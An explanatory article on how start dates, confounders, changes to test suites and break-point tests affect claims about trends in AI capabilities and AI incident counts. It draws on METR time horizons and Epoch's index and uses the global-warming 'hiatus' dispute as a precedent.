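# Do trends in AI capabilities and incidents hold up? Start dates, confounders and robustness checks

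## What does a trend claim assert, and what can distort it?

A trend claim is a statement that some measured quantity is rising, falling, speeding up or slowing down over time. Researchers, journalists and governments make many such claims about artificial intelligence, mostly about what AI models can do and the harm AI systems cause. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of software task the best models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the yearly AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56.4% more than in 2023.

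Each figure depends on a window (the span from the trend's start date to its end date), a measure, and a way of collecting data. Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Their window runs from 2019 to 2025, their measure is the time that skilled people need for each of 170 tasks, and their data come from 12 leading models that METR chose and ran itself. The AI Index compares two calendar years by counting incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and it counts each one equally. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database relies on media reports and that its totals for past years keep changing. The 2023 baseline for the 56.4% figure can therefore change after the percentage is published.

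People tend to leave out these conditions when they repeat a claim. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reports METR's result as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. It omits the start date and presents a doubling in task length as a doubling in how good AI is, which METR did not measure.

### How researchers put a number on capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. It stops being useful when it saturates, which happens when the best models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Individual benchmarks are saturating faster and faster. A score on one benchmark also can't be converted into a score on another. METR gets around both problems by expressing ability in human working time.

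A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to human time. The time horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. Kwa and colleagues used this method to estimate time horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025).

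A time horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time horizon also doesn't cleanly separate the tasks a model can do from those it can't. METR's running page of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, puts GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

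The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single score inferred from its results on many benchmarks. The scores have no natural unit such as hours and serve to compare models. Trends in either measure usually follow a frontier series, which includes only models that beat every earlier model when they were released. Such a series can never fall, however the models it leaves out perform.

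Suppose the longest time horizon is one hour in January, two hours in July, four the next January and eight the July after. The doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate, is six months. On an ordinary chart the curve gets steeper and steeper. On a log scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples, the points lie on a straight line because every doubling has the same height. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line of this sort.

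A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold. An incident count that rises by 56.4% every year doubles about every nineteen months. Two yearly totals cannot show that growth is steady, but Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reported a third, 362 incidents in 2025, a further rise of 55%.

A straight line on METR's chart shows steady growth in human time, which may not be steady growth in ability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

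To say that AI is "improving exponentially", one needs a scale on which a unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for heat. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. This most affects claims about the shape of a trend, such as whether growth is exponential or speeding up. It affects claims about direction much less, since o3 is better than GPT-2 on any sensible scale.

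### What a count of incidents is made of

An incident is one event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Wanyoike (2025) similarly defines incidents as harms or near-harms from AI systems in real use. A report is one account of such an event, so one incident may have dozens of reports. The two terms are easily confused. For example, Stanford HAI placed its figure of 233 incidents under a heading about the rising number of "AI incident reports".

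Several things have to happen before an event becomes an entry in a database, and the count depends on all of them:

recorded count = exposure × harm per unit of use × reporting rate × share accepted by the database

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which an incident could happen. Exposure multiplied by the harm per unit of use gives the number of incidents that occurred. The reporting rate is the share of those incidents that somebody reports publicly. The last factor depends on the database's intake, which is how it finds, accepts and dates incidents.

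Because the factors multiply, their growth compounds. If exposure and the reporting rate each rise by 25%, the recorded count rises by 56%, almost exactly the AI Index's figure, even if AI is no more dangerous per use and the database includes reported incidents no more readily. The 25% figures are hypothetical and show only how small the changes need to be to produce such a rise.

A confounder is something outside the claim that changes over time and also affects the measured quantity, so what counts as one depends on the claim. Growth in exposure is a confounder if the claim is that AI systems are becoming more dangerous to use. If the claim is that AI is hurting more people than it used to, growth in exposure is part of the trend being claimed, and only the reporting rate and the intake are confounders. People who quote incident counts seldom make clear which claim they mean.

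Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* links the growth in recorded incidents to the wider presence of AI systems, which is a plausible exposure explanation. The same article also shows how much the counts depend on how incidents are collected and accepted. The OECD's monitor has lately averaged more than 300 incidents a month, while the AI Incident Database recorded 362 in all of 2025. Both cover the same world, so the tenfold gap has to come from how each one finds incidents and what it counts as one.

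An invented series over three years shows what these factors can do together.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI | 1 billion | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Incidents per million uses | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents that happened | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Share accepted | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| **Recorded count** | **100** | **300** | **300** |

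From year 1 to year 2 the recorded count triples, although each use of AI is as risky as before. Use has doubled, newspapers have taken more interest, and the database's editors have accepted more borderline cases. In year 3 the risk per use doubles, but the count stays the same because reporters have lost interest and the editors have become stricter. Someone who saw only the bottom row would report a surge in year 2 and a levelling-off in year 3, and would be wrong about the risk per use both times. Changes in reporting and acceptance contributed to both errors.

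Undercounting distorts a growth rate only if the fraction of incidents recorded changes over time. Our World in Data considers the true number of incidents probably higher than the recorded number, and that is surely right, but a database that records one incident in ten every year still gives the correct growth rate.

### The same distortions in capability scores

A capability score similarly reflects more than a model's ability. It also depends on the test and the testing conditions, and scores exist only for the models that somebody chose to test. Again, a constant error does not distort the trend. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one model's time horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon together. They add that even if every measurement were off by a factor of ten, the trend would still point to AI agents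 doing days or weeks of human software work within a decade.

Trend claims are vulnerable to errors that differ between old models and new ones. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task suite, the set of tasks it uses to compute time horizons, from 170 tasks to 228. METR (2026) reported that the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214. Although the models had not changed, GPT-5's horizon went from about 16 times as long as GPT-4's to about 59 times as long. METR regards the new suite as better, and its new estimates mostly fall inside the old margins of error, which were very wide.

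Testing conditions include the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. METR also changed this software, from an in-house system, Vivaria, to one called Inspect, and ran several models on both with the old tasks. GPT-4o had a time horizon of 9.2 minutes on Vivaria and 6.0 on Inspect, while o3 had 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. The growth from GPT-4o to o3 is therefore tenfold on Vivaria and thirteenfold on Inspect. An analyst who took GPT-4o's figure from Inspect and o3's from Vivaria would find nearly sixteenfold growth, and one who did the reverse would find about eight and a half. Three of these models later ran on the enlarged suite, where the two systems gave almost the same results, so this distortion seems to have been small in METR's published trend.

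The choice of models can also distort a trend. METR tells readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models", because it lacks the capacity to test every release. Outsiders can test how much the selection matters by redrawing a chart with different models. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) does this with a METR chart of Anthropic's models, using in turn only the public models, only the Opus family, and only the largest family of each period. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded from its own evidence that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. dprkay thinks the points are fitted about as well by a one-off jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Progress speeds up on both readings, but they differ on how much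 of the rise will continue.

Confounders can also distort trends in capabilities. Epoch AI found that the measures on which progress had accelerated were concentrated in programming and mathematics, fields that AI companies have deliberately targeted and in which a computer can check the answers. A faster rise there may not mean a faster rise elsewhere. Confounders can also hide progress, usually because a test is saturated. A model that already scores near the maximum looks as if it has stalled even when it is still improving. METR already marks its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

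A benchmark score can also become a worse measure of the ability people care about. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from inside their companies, and found the extrapolated ones 33 and 41 times as long. Much of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks are tidier than office work and Naam's figures are extrapolations, not METR measurements. A fixed gap would not affect the trend, but Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. If so, the benchmark trend overstates the growth in useful work.

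### Who relies on trend claims

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes how optimists, people worried about AI safety and company chiefs have all built on METR's chart, some of them to support conclusions about jobs or catastrophe, which it does not measure. foxphilip's explainer for policymakers, *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, advises anyone with time for only one indicator to watch this chart, and calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a broad synthesis of the science of AI capabilities and risks.

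In their safety frameworks, many developers have also committed to using capability measures to decide which safeguards a model needs. The doubled rate of progress comes from an outside review of one such developer, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers cannot fully retrace the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

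Forecasters rely on these trends most directly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast made that January from a longest measured time horizon of about five hours and the doubling time since 2019. These implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Cotra was unsure whether growth had sped up and raised the median guess to 24 hours. Seven weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The forecast depended heavily on the period used to estimate the doubling time. Starting from five hours, METR's doubling time of 196.5 days for the period since 2019 leads to about 18 hours a year later, while its 88.6 days for the period since 2024 leads to about 87 hours.

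## How much does the start date change the growth rate?

In January 2026 METR published the doubling time of its time horizons for three start dates, calculated once with its original tasks and once with the enlarged suite, which it calls Time Horizon 1.1.

| Window starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days (162 to 223) | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold |
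| 2023 | 165.3 days (129 to 211) | 130.8 days (107 to 161) | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17-fold |

The ranges are METR's confidence intervals, which it gave for three of the six estimates. Moving the start from 2019 to 2024 cuts the doubling time by 44% on the original tasks and by 55% on the enlarged suite. On the enlarged suite, the interval for the 2023 start contains neither of the doubling times for the other two start dates. METR calculated that interval by resampling tasks and runs at random, so it shows how much the result might change with a different sample of tasks, but not with a different start date, which matters more here.

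The 196.5-day figure also combines results from two test suites. METR did not rerun OpenAI's early models GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so the window starting in 2019 uses their old time horizons alongside new ones for later models.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months. METR published a figure of seven months with that plot, for a window starting in 2019. Four months is close to the 131 days of the 2023 window. A change of start date is enough to produce this difference, so the two figures alone don't show that progress has nearly doubled its pace.

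### What the choice does to a forecast

Kwa and colleagues forecast when models would reach a time horizon of 167 hours, the working time in a month. They chose a month partly because new employees start to produce economic value after about that long. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a time horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. Getting from there to 167 hours, or 10,020 minutes, takes log₂(10,020 / 320) = 4.97 doublings. Each date in the table is the release date plus 4.97 times the doubling time.

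| Window starts in | Days needed | 167 hours reached | Time horizon implied for early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 976 | late July 2028 | 20 hours |
| 2023 | 650 | early September 2027 | 39 hours |
| 2024 | 440 | early February 2027 | 101 hours |

Changing the start date moves the forecast by almost 18 months, more than the uncertainty about Opus 4.5's time horizon does. METR's interval for that model runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and going from one end to the other shifts the forecast by about 14 months if the trend starts in 2019 and about six months if it starts in 2024.

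The forecast also depends on the chosen starting level. Kwa and colleagues' central forecast was mid-2029, about a year later than the July 2028 in the table, although the doubling times are nearly the same. They extrapolated from the fitted line, which put late 2025 at about two hours, whereas the table starts from a model that scored more than five hours. Starting from the latest record-holder assumes that its whole lead over the line is real and will last, but some of that lead may be random measurement error.

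Extrapolating the trend from each of the three windows gives time horizons of about 7, 8 and 9.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came 73 days after Opus 4.5. METR's estimate of 12 hours, which led Cotra to call an earlier forecast too conservative, was above all three. The estimate's very wide interval contains these predictions, so the result favours the 2024 window only slightly.

Testing later models on the same tasks cannot show which of the three forecasts is right, because the forecasts moved far enough apart only after they had passed the range the test can reliably measure. By early December 2026 they differ fivefold, but all of them are above 16 hours, where METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR stopped adding models to the original plot in May 2026, as Nguyen and Fithian note. Its November update includes much longer tasks, but time horizons from a changed set of tasks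 do not simply continue the old series.

### Why the models at the ends matter most

Kwa and colleagues fitted their line by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. Let x be a model's release date and y the base-2 logarithm of its time horizon. The slope of the line is then the number of doublings per unit of time:

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

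Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages, and the doubling time is 1 divided by the slope. The slope is a weighted sum of the y values, with each model weighted in proportion to the distance between its release date and the average date. The oldest and newest models therefore affect the slope most, and statisticians say they have high leverage. A model released exactly on the average date has no effect on the slope, even if its time horizon is wrong by a factor of ten.

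A later start date removes the oldest models, so the newest models have more influence on the slope. This example uses twelve frontier models from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5, placed at their release dates. If Opus 4.5's time horizon were twice as long as METR measured, the doubling time since 2019 would fall from 196.5 days to about 192, and the doubling time since 2024 would fall from 88.6 days to about 80.

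Short windows also give noisier slope estimates. If the points scatter around the line with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the slope is σ / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)². For n models spread evenly over a window of length L, the sum under the root is about nL²/12, so halving L doubles the standard error if n stays the same. If models appear at a constant rate, halving the window also halves n, which makes the standard error about 2.8 times as large, and a window a quarter as long has a standard error eight times as large.

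METR's data contain few early models, so starting in 2023 instead of 2019 removes about four of the nearly seven years but only three models. If each time horizon is typically half a doubling from the trend line, the standard error of the growth rate is about 0.07 doublings a year for the window starting in 2019 and 0.4 for the one starting in 2024. That gives a rough 95% interval of 70 to 120 days for the 2024 doubling time, for which METR published no interval. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their 2024–25 trend because it was based on only seven frontier models. But 196.5 days is far outside the rough interval, so random scatter alone probably does not explain the gap.

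Short windows can also give inconsistent estimates. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. Five months later, METR's fit since 2024 on the original tasks gave 108.9 days, shorter than the estimate for either year. Models released after August, especially Opus 4.5, had been added at the end of the series, where they affected the slope most. Fitting each year separately also leaves out any jump between the last model of one year and the first of the next, which a single fit includes.

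Growth may look faster from late start dates partly because time horizons are measured in human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. On the new suite, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in early 2025. Windows that start in 2023 or 2024 therefore begin while the best models are crossing this range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth is exponential.

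### Plotting the slope against the start date

An analyst can show the effect of the start date by fixing the end date, refitting the line from every start date, and plotting each slope against its start date. If the plot is flat, the growth rate does not depend on the start date. If it drifts, a single growth rate averages over periods that grew at different rates. Some variation in the slope is normal towards the right of the plot, where the windows are short and the intervals are wider.

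The shape of the drift can help show how growth changed. The table gives the slopes, in doublings a year, for three invented histories. Each has many evenly spaced models, and all the windows end in December 2025. In the "break" history, growth is 1.5 doublings a year until the end of 2023 and 4 afterwards. In the "smooth" one, it rises steadily from 0.25 to 3.75.

| Window starts in January | Constant growth | Break | Smooth acceleration |
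|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2021 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 2023 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 2025 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

All three histories give the same slope when the fit starts in 2019. If the growth rate changed at a break point, the plot of fitted slope against start date levels off once the start date passes that point. If growth accelerated smoothly, the plot keeps rising. Each slope then equals the growth rate at the midpoint of its window, so even the shortest window understates current growth.

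METR's doubling times on the new suite convert to 1.9 doublings a year for the trend starting in 2019, 2.8 for 2023 and 4.1 for 2024. The rate is higher the later the trend starts, but three start dates are too few to show whether it levels off.

Neighbouring points on such a plot also share most of their data, because each window contains all the shorter ones. One unusually high model at the end raises every slope, especially those of short windows, which can look like a smooth acceleration. Redrawing the plot without the latest model or two shows whether the change in slope depends on them.

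In 2025, Kwa and colleagues fitted a trend to only the models from 2023 on, leaving out the very short tasks they had built for older models. Growth was about 20% faster than since 2019, and they judged that the two trends agreed. By January 2026, on the new task suite, the doubling rate since 2023 was 50% higher than since 2019.

### Good and bad reasons for a late start

Better data is one valid reason to start a trend later, whatever slope results. METR could no longer run the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it tested similar models instead. GPT-2 could not work with METR's agent software, so METR entered a score of zero for it on all the longer tasks. The time horizons of these early models depend on 66 very short tasks. In a later note published by METR, one of the paper's main authors rated these tasks below some easy benchmarks in quality. An analyst could drop all three models for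 these reasons without looking at the chart.

According to the same note, the early errors hardly matter because the slope is similar whether GPT-2's time horizon was half a second or three seconds. In the twelve-model series used above, that sixfold difference changes the doubling time by about an eighth. This effect is small given that GPT-2 has the most leverage of any point in the series, and it is much smaller than the effect of starting in 2023.

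A known change in how developers build models can also justify a late start date, if the analyst can date the change without using the trend itself. Whether the pace really changed in 2024 is a separate question.

If a start date is chosen because the trend is steep from there, the faster growth rate has to be tested on later data. Kwa and colleagues first suggested a faster trend from 2024 partly because OpenAI's o3 lay well above their long-run line, so a fair test needed models released afterwards. On the original tasks, o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025. By late November, the frontier would have reached about 200 minutes at the paper's long-run doubling time of 207 days, or about 275 minutes at the 143 days it estimated from 2024 models alone. Opus 4.5 then scored 289 minutes. This supports the faster trend, but only weakly, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on those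 tasks runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

Starting from a low year can also exaggerate growth in counts of harm. For example, the AI Incident Database had a low total in 2022, so growth measured from that year looks especially large.

### The precedent of the global warming "hiatus"

Climate scientists have had a long dispute about how the start date affects a trend. The year 1998 was exceptionally hot, largely because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. A trend line that starts in 1998 comes out shallow because its first point is high, and the first and last points affect the slope most. Many people described the years that followed as a "hiatus" or slowdown in global warming.

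*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) tested a version of the claim with a slightly later start. Fyfe and colleagues had written in 2016 that warming from 2001 to 2014 was significantly slower than from 1972 to 2000. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record, the rate fell from 0.0172°C a year to 0.0030°C. A single 14-year period picked at random would show so little warming less than 2% of the time. But 2001–2014 had drawn attention because warming was slow, so it was not a random pick.

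Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore generated 10,000 artificial 43-year records, each combining the steady earlier trend with random variation of the observed size. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year stretch had as little warming as 2001–2014. For NASA's record the figure was 73%, compared with less than 10% for one random period. Even these figures are too favourable to the slowdown claim, because people also chose the 14-year length after seeing the data.

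The claim also had the weakness of comparing two separate lines that did not meet in 2001. This lets the temperature jump as well as change slope, and a simple comparison of slopes ignores the jump. Rahmstorf and colleagues applied the Chow test, which allows for both, and got p-values of 0.064 for HadCRUT4 and 0.295 for the record of NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, before correcting for the search through windows. When they required the lines to meet, none of their five records showed a change of slope with even 80% confidence. ryan_greenblatt's separate fits to AI progress in each year also let the lines jump.

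Easterling and Wehner had described singling out the years since 1997 as cherry-picking. Stockwell and Cox (2009) defended the late start in *Structural break models of climatic regime-shifts*. They reported that a Chow test found a significant change around 1997 and that the oceans had shifted at the same time. Independent evidence of a cause is the right kind of defence, but the standard Chow test assumes that the analyst chose the date beforehand. Rahmstorf and colleagues, with data up to 2016, also found no change point after 1980 in any of their five records.

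*Inference Related to Common Breaks in a Multivariate System* (2018) makes the same complaint about some studies of the slowdown, including work by Foster and Rahmstorf, which it says tested arbitrarily selected periods. It also cites an argument that the slowdown was real because the warming influence of greenhouse gases had been growing more slowly.

Failing to find a change does not prove that none happened, because year-to-year variation can obscure a small one. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, recounts that one team could not detect an acceleration in warming in data up to 2023, while Foster and Rahmstorf reported one with over 98% confidence once they had data for 2024.

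Vera-Valdés then tested 432 overlapping windows, all starting in 1970, and corrected for the number of tests. Acceleration became detectable in three of five records, in windows that ended between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Moving the start between 1955 and 1980 changed which records showed detectable acceleration. Vera-Valdés also proves that a test for a break will eventually detect and date one even in a series that only accelerates smoothly. Dating an AI speed-up to a particular month from a bend in a chart has the same problem.

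Noise is a much smaller problem for METR's trend than for temperature. The random variation in HadCRUT4 is about as large as six years of warming, so 14 years of warming is little more than twice the noise. METR's 2024 window covers about six doublings, from roughly 5 minutes for GPT-4o to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, with errors of about one doubling either way. Chance could easily produce an apparent pause in warming, but it is much less likely to have produced the whole difference between doubling times of 196.5 and 88.6 days. The larger doubts about METR's figures concern the test and the choice of models.

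### Errors of level and errors of slope

METR defends its forecasts by arguing that growth is steep enough to make errors in the level of its time horizons unimportant. If every time horizon were ten times too long, models would need another 3.3 doublings to reach any given target. At 196.5 days per doubling, that is a delay of a little under two years (METR says about two). At the 2024 rate, the delay is about ten months. The argument is sound for an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor, because such an error moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

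METR's defence does not cover errors in slope. An error in level causes the same delay however distant the target, but the delay from an error in slope grows with every doubling needed to reach it. Switching from the 2019 doubling time to the 2024 one shortens each doubling by 108 days. For a one-month time horizon, that changes the forecast as much as a 6.6-fold error in level would at the 2019 rate. For a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the two forecasts are two and a half years apart. Naam's claim that the gap between benchmarks and office work is widening is also about slope, so the defence does not answer it.

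Errors in estimated task times change the measured growth rate when they are proportionally larger for some task lengths than for others. Kwa and colleagues found a likely case when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated completion times. The doubling time was around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspected the time estimates, which assumed an engineer who already knew the code. Learning the code takes up much of the time on an easy problem but little of it on a hard one, so leaving it out would make the weaker models' time horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

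METR's suite could have a similar fault among its longest tasks. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. The METR note accepts that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, but argues that such errors barely affect the doubling time because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

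That reply works less well for later start dates. Suppose the estimates for the longest tasks are double the true values, and the error shrinks steadily to zero for the shortest tasks in the window. One of the measured doublings would then come from the error. The series since 2019 contains about 13 doublings, so the true doubling time would be about 8% longer than the measured one. The series since 2024 contains about six, so the true doubling time would be 20% longer.

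In an independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people changed the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. If METR did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, and METR's figures would understate recent growth.

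## Did AI progress really speed up in 2024?

The estimated growth rate of METR's series is higher the later the window starts, as it would be if progress had sped up partway through. Many researchers now date a speed-up to 2024. This claim can mean that scores rose faster, that the ability behind the scores rose faster, or that the faster pace will last. The evidence is good for the claim about scores, weaker for the one about ability, and weakest for the one about the future.

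### Did the scores rise faster?

Epoch AI first tested the idea on the ECI, with data from December 2021 to December 2025. It scored 149 models, kept the 17 that had set a new record, and fitted two straight lines joined at a break point, the date when the slope changes. The best fit had the break on 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, nearly twice as fast. Applied to METR's time horizons, the same method gave a 40% speed-up in October 2024.

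The 17 records don't fit two straight lines neatly. The record rose from 104 in December 2021 to 125.8 with GPT-4 in March 2023, about 17 points a year. Claude 3 Opus, released nearly a year later, beat GPT-4 by less than a point. The record then climbed to 154 by November 2025. The figure of 8.3 points a year therefore averages a fast rise and a near-halt, and spring 2024 may mark the end of a pause more than the start of a new trend.

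The sprint is the least certain part of this history, because few models from that time have scores on many benchmarks. The interval for DeepMind's Gopher, the first model in the series, runs from 82 to 110. Epoch AI advises caution with all scores from before 2023. Excluding them hardly changes its conclusion, but the slow period then consists mostly of the year in which GPT-4 had no clear rival.

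### How to test for a break point

The two-line fit uses the equation

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

where t is the release date and τ (tau) is the break point. The slope is b before the break and b + c after it. If c is zero, the history is a single straight line. For any given τ, least squares supplies a, b and c. Epoch AI tried 5,000 values of τ and kept the one with the smallest residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the total squared distance between the records and the fitted line.

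A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because c can be zero. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore charges for each extra parameter:

BIC = n·ln(RSS / n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of parameters, and a lower BIC is better. The straight line has two parameters and the bent line has four (a, b, c and τ). With 17 records, the two extra parameters add 2 × ln 17 = 5.67 to the bent line's BIC, but its closer fit lowered it by 9.07. Its BIC was therefore 3.4 lower than the straight line's, at 47.0 against 50.4. That corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data are 5.7 times as probable if the line bends as if it doesn't, which is moderate evidence for a bend. When the researchers redrew the records at random 2,000 times, the bent line had the lower BIC about 80% of the time.

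Searching for the best break date makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Trying 5,000 candidate dates gives many chances to find a spurious bend, though fewer than 5,000 independent ones, because neighbouring dates fit almost equally well. BIC counts the date as one parameter, which is arguably too lenient. Counting it as two would shrink the bent line's BIC advantage from 3.4 to about 0.6, and counting it as three would favour the straight line.

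The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out a correction for this in 1993. His sup-F test is a version of the Chow test for analysts who searched for the break date. The F statistic compares the error that the second line removes with the error that remains. The analyst computes it at every candidate date and compares the largest value with a threshold meant for the largest of many values. The published ECI figures imply an F of about 10. An F of 4.6 would have been significant at the 5% level if somebody had named 8 April 2024 in advance, but after a search, Andrews's threshold is about 9. The bend passes narrowly. However, his thresholds assume far more than 17 data points and no underlying trend in the dates, so only a simulation could give the exact threshold for this data.

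The date of the break is less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the ECI's break runs from March 2023 to August 2024. An outside analyst ran a similar test on METR's record-setting models and also found that two lines had a better BIC than one. When the analyst repeated the fit a few thousand times, each time removing a random 20% of the points, half of the break dates fell between late February and early May 2024. The earliest 5% fell around the start of 2023 or before, and the latest 5% fell after mid-May 2024. Epoch's method put the break in METR's series in October 2024, so the two analyses disagree by about half a year.

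OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. They could have caused the speed-up even though the estimated break falls in spring 2024, a mismatch that at first made the outside analyst hesitate. The method fits two lines that must meet, so if reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the second line has to start climbing early to reach the higher level. When Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models in September 2026, it found a gap of almost five points between them on the day o1-mini came out. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before that release. The method would therefore give a date around spring even if the whole change came in September.

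### Forecasting as a harder test

The first analysis compared the bent line only with a straight line, not with curves that accelerate smoothly. In April 2026 Epoch AI extended the comparison to eight curves and four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. The curves were a straight line, a line with a break located by search, a pair of independent lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and five curves that accelerate smoothly. The steepest of these five is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

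The researchers then tested how well each curve forecast results they had held back. For the ECI, they fitted the curves to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far each one missed the later scores. They added the next data point, refitted, and repeated this until the data ran out, a procedure called expanding-window cross-validation. A curve that bends to follow random variation in past data forecasts badly, so the procedure penalises needless flexibility without a formula like BIC. The researchers decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their typical error over the six months after each cut-off.

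The two independent lines forecast best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the result supports an acceleration but doesn't establish its shape or size. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best.

Forecasting tests reduce hindsight but don't remove it. By April 2026 it was clear that reasoning models had mattered, but someone choosing curves in mid-2024 might not have included one that treated them separately. The forecasts from different cut-offs also share many later models, so the test has fewer independent trials than it seems to.

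A model released after the first analysis, whose data ended in December 2025, gives a cleaner test. In the September 2026 version of the ECI, Gemini 3 Pro set the starting point with a score of 153.1 in November 2025. From there, the record would have reached about 158 by 9 June 2026 at the old pace of 8.3 points a year, or about 162 at the new pace of 15.5. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, scored 162.5, close to the projection from the new pace.

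### Could a busier release schedule explain it?

A frontier series tracks released models, and companies now release them more often. GPT-4 held the ECI record for almost a year from March 2023. Reasoning models alone set 13 new records between September 2024 and June 2026.

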